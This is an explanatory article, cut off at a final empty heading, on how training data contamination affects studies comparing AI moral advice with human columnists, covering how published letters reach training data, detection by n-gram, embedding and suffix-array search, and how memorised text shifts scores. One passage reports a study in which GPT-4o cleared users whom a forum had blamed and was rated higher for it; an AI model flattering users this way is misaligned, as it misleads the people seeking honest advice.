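# Detecting training data contamination when AI advice and moral judgment are compared with human experts

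## What contamination means when there is no answer key

Training data contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes a test item, its answer or a close equivalent. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. Most work on contamination concerns exams with an answer key, where a model that has memorized the key can score well without being able to solve the problems. Since 2023, researchers have also compared models with advice columnists, ethicists and crowds of forum users, often on already published letters and dilemmas. These items may come with a human reply, but nobody can mark either the human's or the model's answer as simply correct.

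One of these items is a letter that *The New York Times* printed in 2023 in its ethics column, "The Ethicist". A 44-year-old man, married for ten years, asks whether he should tell his spouse that he receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund. When they met 15 years earlier, he said he worked as a consultant, but he has never held a full-time job. His spouse is a doctor who works long hours. His family has always advised him to keep quiet about money, but the secret has begun to weigh on him. The columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, answered him in print. In a Wharton School experiment reported in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) gave this letter and 19 others from the column to OpenAI's GPT-4 and had people judge its advice against Appiah's. The result was close to a tie.

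The version of GPT-4 in that experiment, gpt4-0314, had training data up to September 2021, and OpenAI had not modified it since March 2023. The 20 letters appeared between May and August 2023, so the trust-fund letter was not in its training data. A model trained later on fresh web pages may well have seen the letter, along with Appiah's reply and other people's opinions of both. Whether a letter is contaminated therefore depends on the model being tested. Rerunning the 2023 experiment with a newer model is a different test, even with the same 20 letters.

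### How text reaches a model

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model receives stretches of text and predicts each next word fragment. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the fragment that came next more probable. After repeating this over an enormous body of text, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, including an advice column. It can also reproduce some passages because the weights retain enough information about them, although the weights don't contain stored copies of pages.

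In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In the last stage, people compare or grade the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights so that the model gives more of the kind of answer those raters favour. A published letter can enter at any stage. The pretraining data may include a web page that carries it, a letter with its reply already has the form of a fine-tuning example, and someone who needs a hard question for the rating stage may copy one from a newspaper.

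The rating stage also complicates comparisons, even if no letters leaked into the training data. Terwiesch and Meincke concede that GPT-4's good marks might come directly from this training, which probably steers a model away from controversy and towards agreeable answers. Tuning a model to please one group of raters gives it an advantage with another group, and searching its training data for the letter would not reveal this.

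A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contain little or nothing. Outsiders can rarely check it. For gpt4-0314, the date of the weights gives a firmer bound. If nobody changed them after March 2023, the model cannot have trained on text first written that May, even if the stated cutoff of September 2021 was somewhat off. We can infer much less from a newer model's cutoff. If it falls after the summer of 2023, the model could have trained on the letter, but we can't tell from the date whether it did.

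Text that a model receives only in its instructions does not count as contamination, because it does not change the weights. Terwiesch and Meincke included one of Appiah's replies in GPT-4's instructions so that the model would imitate his style. The reply, about a family that wanted to disinherit children who married outside the faith, was too recent to be in the training data, and they left out the question it answered. It could still influence GPT-4's answers, as it could a human ghostwriter's.

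### Three ways of scoring advice

Without an answer key, researchers score moral advice in one of three ways. How a leaked text could help a model depends on the scoring method.

In the Wharton experiment, Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the letter writers which advice helped them, but the writers were anonymous, so raters imagined themselves in the writer's place. Some rated the usefulness of a single piece of advice from 1 to 7. Others saw both the human and the model's replies, without being told their sources, and picked the more useful one. The win rate is the share of these paired comparisons in which raters prefer the model's answer. Raters respond to more than moral quality. *A moral Turing test* had participants judge justifications for moral and other choices, written by people or by models. Participants were less likely to agree with a justification they believed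 a machine had written, whatever its actual source. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns also influenced either their agreement or their guesses about the source. A high win rate is therefore evidence about how a particular group of people judges replies under particular conditions.

A different measure is agreement with a crowd verdict, where the researcher collects human judgments of a scenario, as ratings or forum votes, and measures how often or how closely the model matches them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations concentrate on this kind of match. A verdict is short, often a single word or number, and a model that has memorized it has something very close to an answer key, even though that key records only what most people thought.

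The remaining method takes an expert's published text as the reference answer and measures how similar the model's answer is to it. A crude version counts shared words. More careful versions break the expert's judgment into parts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the baseline. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes a larger effort that assesses models against human-written marking schemes for 1,000 cases. If the expert's text is in the training data, a model can earn marks by reproducing it, and it can gain more this way when the marking scheme captures the expert's reasoning more closely.

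### Degrees of exposure

The trust-fund letter now exists in several forms, and a model may have trained on some of them and not on others.

A model's training data may contain a question without the expert's answer. Terwiesch and Meincke's own paper, for example, reprints the whole letter and GPT-4's answer to it but leaves out Appiah's. A later model trained on the paper would have the question in its data alongside an older model's advice.

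Exposure to the question and reply together is more serious, because the reply is the reference answer. The column contains both. YourTango's *Man Asks How To Confess To His Spouse* quotes much of the letter and several sentences of Appiah's response, in which he urged the man to confess, warned him not to expect "an easy ride" and suggested a couples counsellor. A model could learn the gist of the expert's advice from this article even if the *Times* page was not in its training data.

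A paraphrase retells the same case in different words. *My wife still doesn't know about my trust fund* (Webber, 2025), on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., retells the story in the third person. The age, the length of the marriage, the $25,000, the supposed consultancy and the family's advice all match. But Webber credits the story to a post on the Reddit forum r/Ethics and never mentions the *Times*. Both articles also call the spouse a wife, though the letter does not specify the spouse's gender. Training on text that matches an item in meaning but not in wording is called soft contamination.

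Commentary adds other people's judgments, so a model can learn a verdict and arguments for it from commentary that quotes neither the letter nor the reply. Webber reports that nobody on the forum blamed the man for saying nothing on a first date, but that they judged fifteen years of silence differently and thought he shouldn't expect a calm reaction. YourTango cites financial advisers who compare secrets about money with sexual infidelity.

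The training data may also include other columns by the same author. Terwiesch and Meincke think GPT-4 was very likely trained on earlier work by Appiah, and that this could help explain why its scores and style came close to his. A model trained on enough of his columns could learn how he tends to treat secrets between partners, and so predict much of his answer to a letter that wasn't in its training data.

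The broadest kind of exposure is to writing that gives advice or explores moral questions, such as advice columns, sermons, novels, forum threads and philosophy. Every general-purpose model has trained on this writing, and developers could hardly remove it without removing most of the model's ability to give advice.

Contamination means that the training data included the letter itself, with or without its reply, a close paraphrase, or commentary that gives the answer away. Familiarity with Appiah's other columns or with the genre does not count, since neither contains this letter or its answer. This definition can be hard to apply in practice, because secret money in a marriage is a common theme, and an older letter about a hidden inheritance might be similar enough to count as equivalent.

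### Memorisation and generalisation

Contamination is a fact about the training data. It does not determine the effect on the model, which can train on a text and retain little of it. Memorisation means that the model has stored specific training text and can reproduce it, or that the text shapes its answer to the corresponding test item. Generalisation means that the model applies regularities learned from many texts to a case it has not seen.

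Research on memorisation now considers more than exact copying. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) report evidence that repetition in the training data is a main driver of memorisation, and that removing duplicates reduces it. They also describe work by Shilov and colleagues on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several partly overlapping versions. This matters for texts like the trust-fund letter, which is quoted in one place and retold in another. The survey also includes a proposal by Schwarzschild and colleagues to count a passage as memorised if a much shorter prompt can make the model produce it. By that standard, a model that recited Appiah's whole reply after the first line of the letter would have memorised it. The test would not detect a model that had kept only his conclusion and reworded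 it.

In arithmetic, it is fairly easy to tell whether a model has memorized an answer or worked it out. A model that gives 1,296 for 48 times 27 may have done either, so the tester can ask for 48 times 29, where the only correct answer is 1,392. The tester can make unlimited new problems with known answers, and a model that relies on stored answers will soon fail.

Advice can't be checked this way. If the trust fund pays $20,000 a month instead of $25,000, the sensible advice is the same, so a model that repeats a stored reply does as well as one that thinks the case through. If the tester changes something that matters, people may disagree about what the new answer should be. There are also many good replies to the original letter, so a reply that differs from Appiah's doesn't show that the model reasoned independently or that it made a mistake.

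Good advisers also tend to make the same points. Appiah warned the man that his spouse would wonder "what else you have been hiding". Reddit commenters, in Webber's summary, thought she would ask what else he might be lying about. GPT-4 asked "what else might be lurking in the shadows". Its training data ended almost two years before the letter appeared, so it cannot have taken the thought from Appiah's reply. The point is an obvious one to make about any long-kept secret, and many people must have made it before. If a model from 2025 had written the same sentence, a reader who checked its cutoff might have taken the match for memorisation. Shared substance is weak evidence of contamination, while a shared turn of phrase, or an unusual detail that the letter does not supply, would be stronger evidence.

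Changing the wording of test items gives somewhat better evidence of contamination, though the results can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) made slight changes to 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings then agreed significantly less with people's, by an amount that varied between models. *MORABLES* (2025) similarly tested models on matching fables, which are among the texts most likely to appear in training data, to their morals. The largest models did well, but altered versions revealed a reliance on memorisation and on the position of the answer options.

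When a model's agreement drops on a reworded item, the cause may be memorisation, sensitivity to phrasing or both. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) wrote new scenarios, among them a chemical leak and a sale to a confused elderly customer, and tested nine leading models on five wordings of each. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. Because the scenarios were new, stored copies of them cannot explain that change, and some models are simply very sensitive to phrasing.

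### Moral performance, moral competence and the facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, described a more general form of this difficulty in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," he said. Raters who prefer GPT-4's advice to Appiah's have measured its performance. In May's view, researchers who then credit models with moral expertise are presuming a capacity that nobody can yet test.

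Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to such a test the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Libert and colleagues describe it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. The first description fits contamination more closely, but "patterns" covers much more than a stored letter. A model that was never trained on the trust-fund letter could still assemble a facsimile from thousands of other columns about honesty in marriage. A test of competence therefore needs unseen items, but these are not enough, so Haas and colleagues want questions that are both new and adversarial, such as an altered sperm-donation case in which the familiar response is wrong.

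If models memorise repeated text more readily, a widely reprinted dilemma is much more likely to have been memorised than a letter that appeared once, so each item needs its own check. UAB Reporter's claim that models have "essentially memorized the entire internet" goes too far.

Contamination matters even to someone who cares only about a model's outputs, because people who seek advice bring their own problems, which no newspaper has printed, and a good score on test items the model has already seen may not carry over to them. May and his co-authors recommend evidence of competence partly because they expect it to be the best guide to reliable performance at scale. There is still a respectable case for looking only at outputs. Terwiesch and Meincke argue that, for their purposes, what the technology produces should matter and how it works should not. Health officials found epidemiological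 models useful during the Covid-19 pandemic, though the models had no grasp of suffering. Some philosophers also reserve moral competence for agents that have motives and bear responsibility, and by that strict definition no current model has any, however it answers.

A researcher also can't settle the matter by asking the model for its reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, proposes the hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism", that a model's moral explanations may not reflect the process behind its answer. A model can learn the form of a good explanation from the same columns where it learned the form of good advice.

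GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund letter shows how hard the judgment can be even when contamination is ruled out. According to the reply, the spouse could have chosen whether to work so hard if they had known of a safety net. But the man had written that he repeatedly assured his spouse they did not need to work, because his income was secure. The argument is defensible, since a consultant's earnings offer less security than a trust fund and the spouse never knew the true figures. But it also looks like a stock point about hidden wealth that fits the usual letter on the subject better than this one.

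## How published advice enters training data, and how to search for it there

Nearly everything outsiders know in detail about training data comes from a few models whose developers publish it. The Olmo models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, are the best documented. Commercial developers use many of the same kinds of sources but rarely list them.

### Crawls, forums and licences

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus, contains three trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from web pages, social media, books, scientific papers and other sources. For the model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the pool of web text alone contained eight trillion tokens after the developers removed duplicates. Crawlers can collect advice columns in the same way as other web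 pages. A paywall may block them from the newspaper's own page, but other papers syndicate many columns, and sites such as YourTango quote them at length.

The Olmo 3 team removed exact and near copies of documents, finding the near copies with MinHash, a technique that estimates how much wording two documents share. Two newspapers' printings of one syndicated column may be reduced to one, but an article that retells the reader's letter in new words would remain. The team then repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Since repetition makes memorisation more likely, a column that appeared once on the web could still be strongly memorised. But the team also gave science and software pages much more than their natural share of the mix, which leaves less room for advice.

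Academic papers are a less obvious source. The Olmo 3 team crawled 238 million PDFs, with a cutoff of December 2024, and kept 108 million after filtering. Such a crawl could include papers like Terwiesch and Meincke's, which reprints the trust-fund letter in full. The model's Wikipedia data stops earlier, in March 2023, and its collection of mathematical web pages stops in September 2024. A single training cutoff can therefore hide several dates, and a letter from the summer of 2023 would be too late for the Wikipedia data but early enough for the PDF crawl.

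A saved forum thread can hold a question, the crowd's verdict and the arguments on one page. On Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and strangers reply with a verdict, usually "NTA" (not the asshole) or "YTA" (you're the asshole), and their reasons. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies from the second half of 2024. They assume that language models have trained extensively on this forum, and they rewrote the posts and filtered out any that a model still recognised as coming from it.

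Some forum text is rewritten before a model trains on it. In a short intermediate stage, Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion selected tokens, 5.9 billion of them from "Reddit To Flashcards", a synthetic set of questions and answers. If any of the source threads were about moral quarrels, the model trained on reworded versions that a search for the original sentences would miss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the previous model in the series drew on 2.48 million documents from a September 2024 copy of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most of these documents are technical, but the network also has sites about parenting, the workplace and getting along with other people.

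Publishers and forums also sell AI companies direct access to their text. Reddit reached agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and *The New York Times* reached one with Amazon in 2025. A licence can supply an archive that crawlers can't reach because of a paywall. Outsiders can learn from news of a deal that a company had access to the text, but not which columns or threads went into a particular model.

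### Datasets built from advice

Researchers have been turning published advice into datasets for years. These datasets are tidy and free to download, so a developer may deliberately add one to a training mix.

*Scruples* (2020) comes closest to a leaked answer key because it gives any model trained on it both the full story and the distribution of verdicts. It contains 32,766 anecdotes that people posted between November 2018 and April 2019 to ask whether they had broken a norm, and 626,714 judgments from the community. The median anecdote has eight judgments.

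*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations, including about 12,000 titles from the archive of the newspaper column "Dear Abby", 30,000 from r/AmITheAsshole and 32,000 from another Reddit forum, r/confessions. Paid crowdworkers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb inspired by these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The dataset contains neither the body of the Dear Abby letters nor the columnist's answers. A model trained on it would learn what a letter was about and what a crowdworker thought of that sort of conduct.

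Later projects reused this work. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a paper on the moral question-answering model Delphi, describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgments from earlier datasets, including Social Chemistry and *Moral Stories* (2020). For *Moral Stories*, crowdworkers started from a norm, such as leaving a tip, and invented a situation in which a character could follow or break it. For *DailyDilemmas* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and Choi had GPT-4 write dilemmas based on actions from Social Chemistry. They generated more than 50,000 dilemmas and kept 1,360, spread evenly over 17 topics.

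A problem sent to Dear Abby can therefore become a headline, then a crowdworker's rule, then a machine-written dilemma with new characters. By the last step, hardly any of the original wording may be left. The central conflict may have survived or changed completely, and the only way to tell is to read both texts.

### Votes as a training signal

Forum votes can also influence a model through the rating stage of training. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, and forums offer millions of comparisons for free. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Each consists of a post and two replies. The dataset marks the later reply as preferred if it has the higher score despite having had less time to collect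 votes.

Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a numerical score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the votes as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly.

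Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried this on a large scale at Alibaba. They compared 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange and found that training on the Stack Exchange pairs carried over best to other tests. They used 15 million Stack Exchange pairs for the main run, then built the resulting model into the company's training process. A chat model trained this way can pick up forum users' preferences in advice without training on the forum's threads, so a thorough search for contamination would have to include the reward model's data.

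### Looking the column up

The routes described so far all work through training, so they can't expose a model to a letter published after its training data were fixed, but live web search can. If a researcher gives the trust-fund letter to a model with a search tool, the model can search for "44-year-old", "trust fund" and "$25,000 a month" and may find the column or YourTango's account of it.

Researchers call this search-time contamination, although nothing enters the training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some in every benchmark it examined. It was especially severe for MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, because answers to nearly a quarter of them could be retrieved from the web. The paper recommends blocking agents from pages that contain test material, and logging their searches and the pages they open so that others can check.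 Logging is especially useful for advice because it can show whether the model opened Appiah's reply, whereas no comparable record exists for training on a closed corpus.

### Searching for shared wording

If the tester has access to the corpus, the simplest check is to search it for the item's own words. The tester calculates what fraction of the item's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a given training document.

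An invented letter contains the sentence "My sister wants me to pay for half of our mother's birthday party, but she never asked me before she booked the hall." A website might paraphrase it as "My sister booked a hall for our mother's birthday without asking, and now she wants me to pay for half of it." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the original has 23 words and therefore 21 runs of three words, starting with "my sister wants" and "sister wants me". Six of these runs also occur in the paraphrase, including "our mother's birthday" and "pay for half".

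| Length of run | Runs in the letter's sentence | Also in the paraphrase | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| 5 words | 19 | 3 | 16% |
| 8 words | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 13 words | 11 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters. The longest stretch the two sentences share, "wants me to pay for half of", is seven words and 27 characters long, so both filters would miss the paraphrase. The 13-word filter can miss even a lightly edited copy. If a website changed only "birthday" to "retirement", no 13-word run would match, because every such run in the sentence includes that word.

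Searching for shorter runs of matching words catches more paraphrases but produces many false alarms. For example, letters about weddings, rent and vets' bills can all contain the phrase "pay for half", and a three-word test would flag them all even though they describe different disputes. Raising n, the number of consecutive words that must match, avoids these false alarms, but the test then finds only copies.

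### Searching for shared meaning

Testers use embedding similarity to try to compare the content of texts instead of their wording. A specialised model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then treats two lists as arrows in space and calculates their cosine similarity by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of each arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

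The birthday paraphrase would probably score highly on this test. A letter in which the sister did ask first and the writer agreed, then changed her mind, might also score highly. The people, the party and the bill are the same, but most readers would give different advice. Embeddings capture what a text is about much better than they capture the one fact that the answer depends on.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how reliably similarity scores identify duplicate programming problems. Fewer than 1% of the pairs they examined with scores below about 0.35 were real duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. The other 15% to 40% of these high-scoring pairs were merely similar, so a person or a model still has to read the pairs. Any cut-off also misses the duplicates that score below it.

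### Exact lookup in open corpora

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array to count how often a phrase occurs in a corpus, because reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. The array has one entry for each position in the corpus, consisting of the text from there onwards. The entries are sorted alphabetically, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find them, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Searching five trillion entries takes about 42 halvings. The program finds the first and last entries that begin with the phrase and calculates the number of occurrences from their positions.

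The public version covers four open corpora with a combined five trillion tokens and typically counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds. A researcher with a letter to check can search for an unusual phrase from it and another from the columnist's reply, then read the documents that contain them. Matches still need interpretation. Liu and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence in the training data is contamination or a quotation that would occur naturally in real use. If a letter opens with a proverb, for example, the proverb will appear throughout the corpus whether or not the letter does.

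*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's answer and searching the model's training data for the same wording. The program first finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps those made of the rarest words, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole exchange. For one Olmo model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data, in under five seconds.

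If an Olmo model gave advice on the trust-fund letter, OLMoTrace could show whether an unusual phrase in the answer also occurred in a saved copy of Appiah's column. Liu and colleagues warn that a document that shares a phrase with an answer did not necessarily cause it. GPT-4's phrase "what else might be lurking in the shadows" consists of stock expressions, so a similar search for it might well return unrelated texts, such as crime novels.

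OLMoTrace also misses source texts when names change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method, because each new name broke the passage into fragments that also appeared in many other documents. Retellings of letters break up the matching text in much the same way when they change "spouse" to "wife" or "sister" to "brother".

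### How common soft contamination is

Spiesberger and colleagues used these methods to find out how much reworded test material a real training corpus contains. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They looked for matches to four benchmarks: simple Python exercises (MBPP), competitive programming problems (CodeForces), logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) and murder mysteries (MuSR).

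For the two programming benchmarks, the researchers picked the candidates with the highest embedding similarity and used one of Google's Gemini models to identify duplicates. A training text counted as a duplicate if it set the benchmark task in other words, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the insight needed to solve it. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The model accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training text set a broader task. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

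Every Python exercise had at least one duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The murder mysteries had none. The data also contained exact copies of at least half the logic puzzle test set. The Olmo developers have since removed these copies. Standard filters would have caught very few of the reworded duplicates. The 13-word test removed 6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the Python duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% and 0.6%.

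The team then measured how such duplicates affect a score. They estimated the rate of duplicates from the Python exercises, where about 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were genuine, or 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item. They applied this rate to the murder mysteries, where they could be sure that the only duplicates in the fine-tuning data were their own. They took half of the 250 mysteries, generated four retellings of each with the same underlying logic but a new story, and mixed these 500 texts into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. They trained three small models on this mixture and, for comparison, on a clean set of the same size.

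On the mysteries with retellings in the training set, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher than the clean ones. On the other half, which had no retellings, they still scored 10 to 11 points higher. Part of the gain for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model got worse during training, falling from 57% to 51%. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice with the format. Each item had only four retellings, but with 125 such items, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery of the same type.

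In a separate experiment with heavier training, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the mysteries but hardly changed on a different set of detective stories. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the improvement extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is thin, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective stories throughout. Results also differed for the other benchmarks. Training on reworded logic puzzles barely helped, while training on reworded Python exercises raised the model's score on a related programming test by 12 points.

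None of these benchmarks involves advice, and all of their items have correct answers, so the size of the effect may differ for advice. The pattern matters more than the size, because if training on retellings of some letters from "The Ethicist" also improved a model's answers to other letters from the column, the model would score about the same on both groups, and a researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that contamination had made no difference.

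### When two letters count as one

Suppose two strangers write to different advice columnists, each about a sister who booked a hall for their mother's birthday without asking and now wants half the money. If a model has trained on one letter and its reply, and a researcher tests it on the other letter, the test case was in a sense already in the training data, even though nobody copied or paraphrased anything.

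Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This standard is fairly clear for programming exercises, because a program written for one task either passes the tests for the other or fails them. Advice has no such tests. The columnist might reasonably answer differently if the second writer has just lost her job, or if her sister paid for the last three parties, even though the letters would look almost identical in any search. A dispute between brothers over a funeral may share hardly any words with the birthday letter but depend on the same principle, that people shouldn't commit someone else's money without asking.

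People also find these matches hard to judge. To check whether their machine-written dilemmas resembled real ones, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, used embeddings to find the three closest dilemmas for each, and judged the 90 matches themselves by four written criteria. They classed half as similar. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce. If researchers with written criteria agree only moderately, an automatic judge of duplicate letters has no firm standard to learn from.

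Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, distinguish four levels of contamination and compare them to what a student might know before an exam. The student may have seen the questions in different wording, picked up general information such as which answer is most often correct, seen the actual questions, or seen the questions with their answers. The stranger's letter resembles the first level. Knowing that r/AmITheAsshole usually sides with the person who posts would belong to the second. In Russo and colleagues' data, 63% of the judgments sided with the poster, so a model that had learned only this tendency could match many verdicts without using the details of the story.

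A strict definition, which counts letters as the same item only if they describe the same events, treats the two birthday letters as separate and does not account for how seeing one could help a model answer the other. A loose definition, which requires only the same conflict, would make it hard to find any family quarrel that counts as unseen. A good argument for the strict definition is that human columnists have read thousands of letters too, and someone with a difficult sister may be glad of an adviser who has met the problem before. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the general point that models may be useful even if they mostly fill in gaps between familiar cases. They reply that developers should then say so, because test scores usually rest on the assumption that training and test data are separate.

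Whether to count an independent letter about the same conflict as a match depends partly on how the AI's answers are scored. If they are scored against a crowd verdict, a stranger's letter with the same decisive facts reveals nearly the whole answer. It reveals less if they are scored against one columnist's published reply, since another columnist may have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. A researcher who searches a corpus could count retellings of the same events separately from independent letters about the same conflict, report both numbers, and let readers decide how much the independent letters matter.

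### Models with closed data

All of these searches require the training data. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish theirs, and Xu and colleagues point out that companies that release a model's weights often keep the data private too. So for most of the models that people compare with columnists, researchers can directly search only a corpus compiled by someone other than the model's developer.

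If a letter and its reply appear in an open crawl from 2024, any developer who was collecting web pages at the time could have had them. A failed search is much less informative. Two of the four corpora in the public infini-gram index, C4 and the Pile, date from 2019 and 2020, so they cannot contain a letter from 2023. Searching only a sample of a corpus also causes misses. In a random 1% sample, a page that occurs once in the corpus has a 1% chance of appearing, and a page with ten scattered copies has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once.

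Contamination is probably more common in closed corpora than in open ones. Some closed corpora are much larger. Spiesberger and colleagues cite training runs for Meta's Llama 4 with 30 trillion tokens, five times the size of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. Developers may also hold licensed archives that no public crawl contains, and many now generate rephrased versions of existing text in bulk, which in effect creates soft duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues add that it would be unfair to think Olmo 3 unusually contaminated, because they could find the duplicates only because its developers were open.

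## How memorised text changes a score, and when it does not

A model that recited a columnist's reply word for word would do very well if researchers measured how closely its reply matched the columnist's. If they instead asked readers which reply was better, it might do worse than a model that had never trained on the column.

### Matching a crowd or an expert

Suppose a researcher measures how often a model agrees with a forum's verdicts. The model matches the crowd whenever it recalls the verdict. It has to judge the remaining posts for itself, and will often agree with the crowd on those too. If r is the share of posts whose verdict it recalls, and a is how often it agrees when it judges for itself, then

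agreement = r + (1 − r) × a

A model that agrees with the crowd 70% of the time unaided and recalls a fifth of the verdicts will score 76%, assuming the recalled posts are no easier than the others. If it agreed only 50% of the time unaided, the same amount of recall would add ten points instead of six. Accurate recall can never lower this score, and it adds most when the crowd is hard to predict.

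A model also scores higher on similarity to an expert's text when it can recall that text. The closest experiment is on machine translation, which is scored by similarity to a human translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted test sentences in the training data of two models, one with a billion parameters and one with eight billion. They scored the models with BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a translation shares with the human one and gives a score out of 100. Planting each sentence together with its human translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by up to about nine. Planting only the sentences or only the translations had small, inconsistent effects.

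If advice works the same way, a web page with both the letter and the reply affects the score much more than a page with only one of them. Terwiesch and Meincke's paper, which reprints the trust-fund letter without Appiah's answer, would have little effect on the score by itself. A letter and reply on separate pages might still have a combined effect, because Kocyigit and colleagues found that a sentence and its translation in different documents raised scores more than the translation alone. Translation is only roughly comparable to advice. A sentence has few good translations, so even a clean model's version will share many words with the human translator's. Two good replies to the same letter may share hardly any, which leaves more room for recitation to raise the score.

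### Beating the columnist

Rater preference works differently. If a model recites Appiah's reply, raters see the same text twice and can only guess, so the model wins about half of these comparisons. If it recites the columnist on a share r of the letters and wins a share w of comparisons with its own replies, then

win rate = r × 50% + (1 − r) × w

A model that would win 70% of the time with its own replies drops to 66% if it recites the columnist's reply to a fifth of the letters. A model that would win only 30% rises to 34%. Copying moves both win rates toward 50% and cannot lift the weaker model's above that. If raters score single replies from 1 to 7, a recited reply should get the same score as the columnist's.

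To beat the columnist, a model has to offer something the columnist's reply lacks. It may give better advice. Its training may also have given it a clear, warm style that readers like in any reply, whether or not it has trained on the letter. Contamination can help a model win too, if the training data include readers' comments on the column. Commenters often point out what a columnist overlooked, and a model could win by combining the columnist's advice with their corrections.

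Raters may also prefer a reply that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine that they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. In each case the forum's top comment had blamed the writer, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Some participants read a GPT-4o reply that cleared them, while others read a reply in the same style that blamed them, using the human commenter's arguments. On average, participants rated the replies that cleared them 9% higher in quality. A model that repeated the commenter's argument from memory would therefore have agreed more with the crowd but received lower quality ratings. The experiment didn't produce a win rate because each participant saw only one reply, but Terwiesch and Meincke's raters also put themselves in the letter writer's place.

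### Two explanations for 61%

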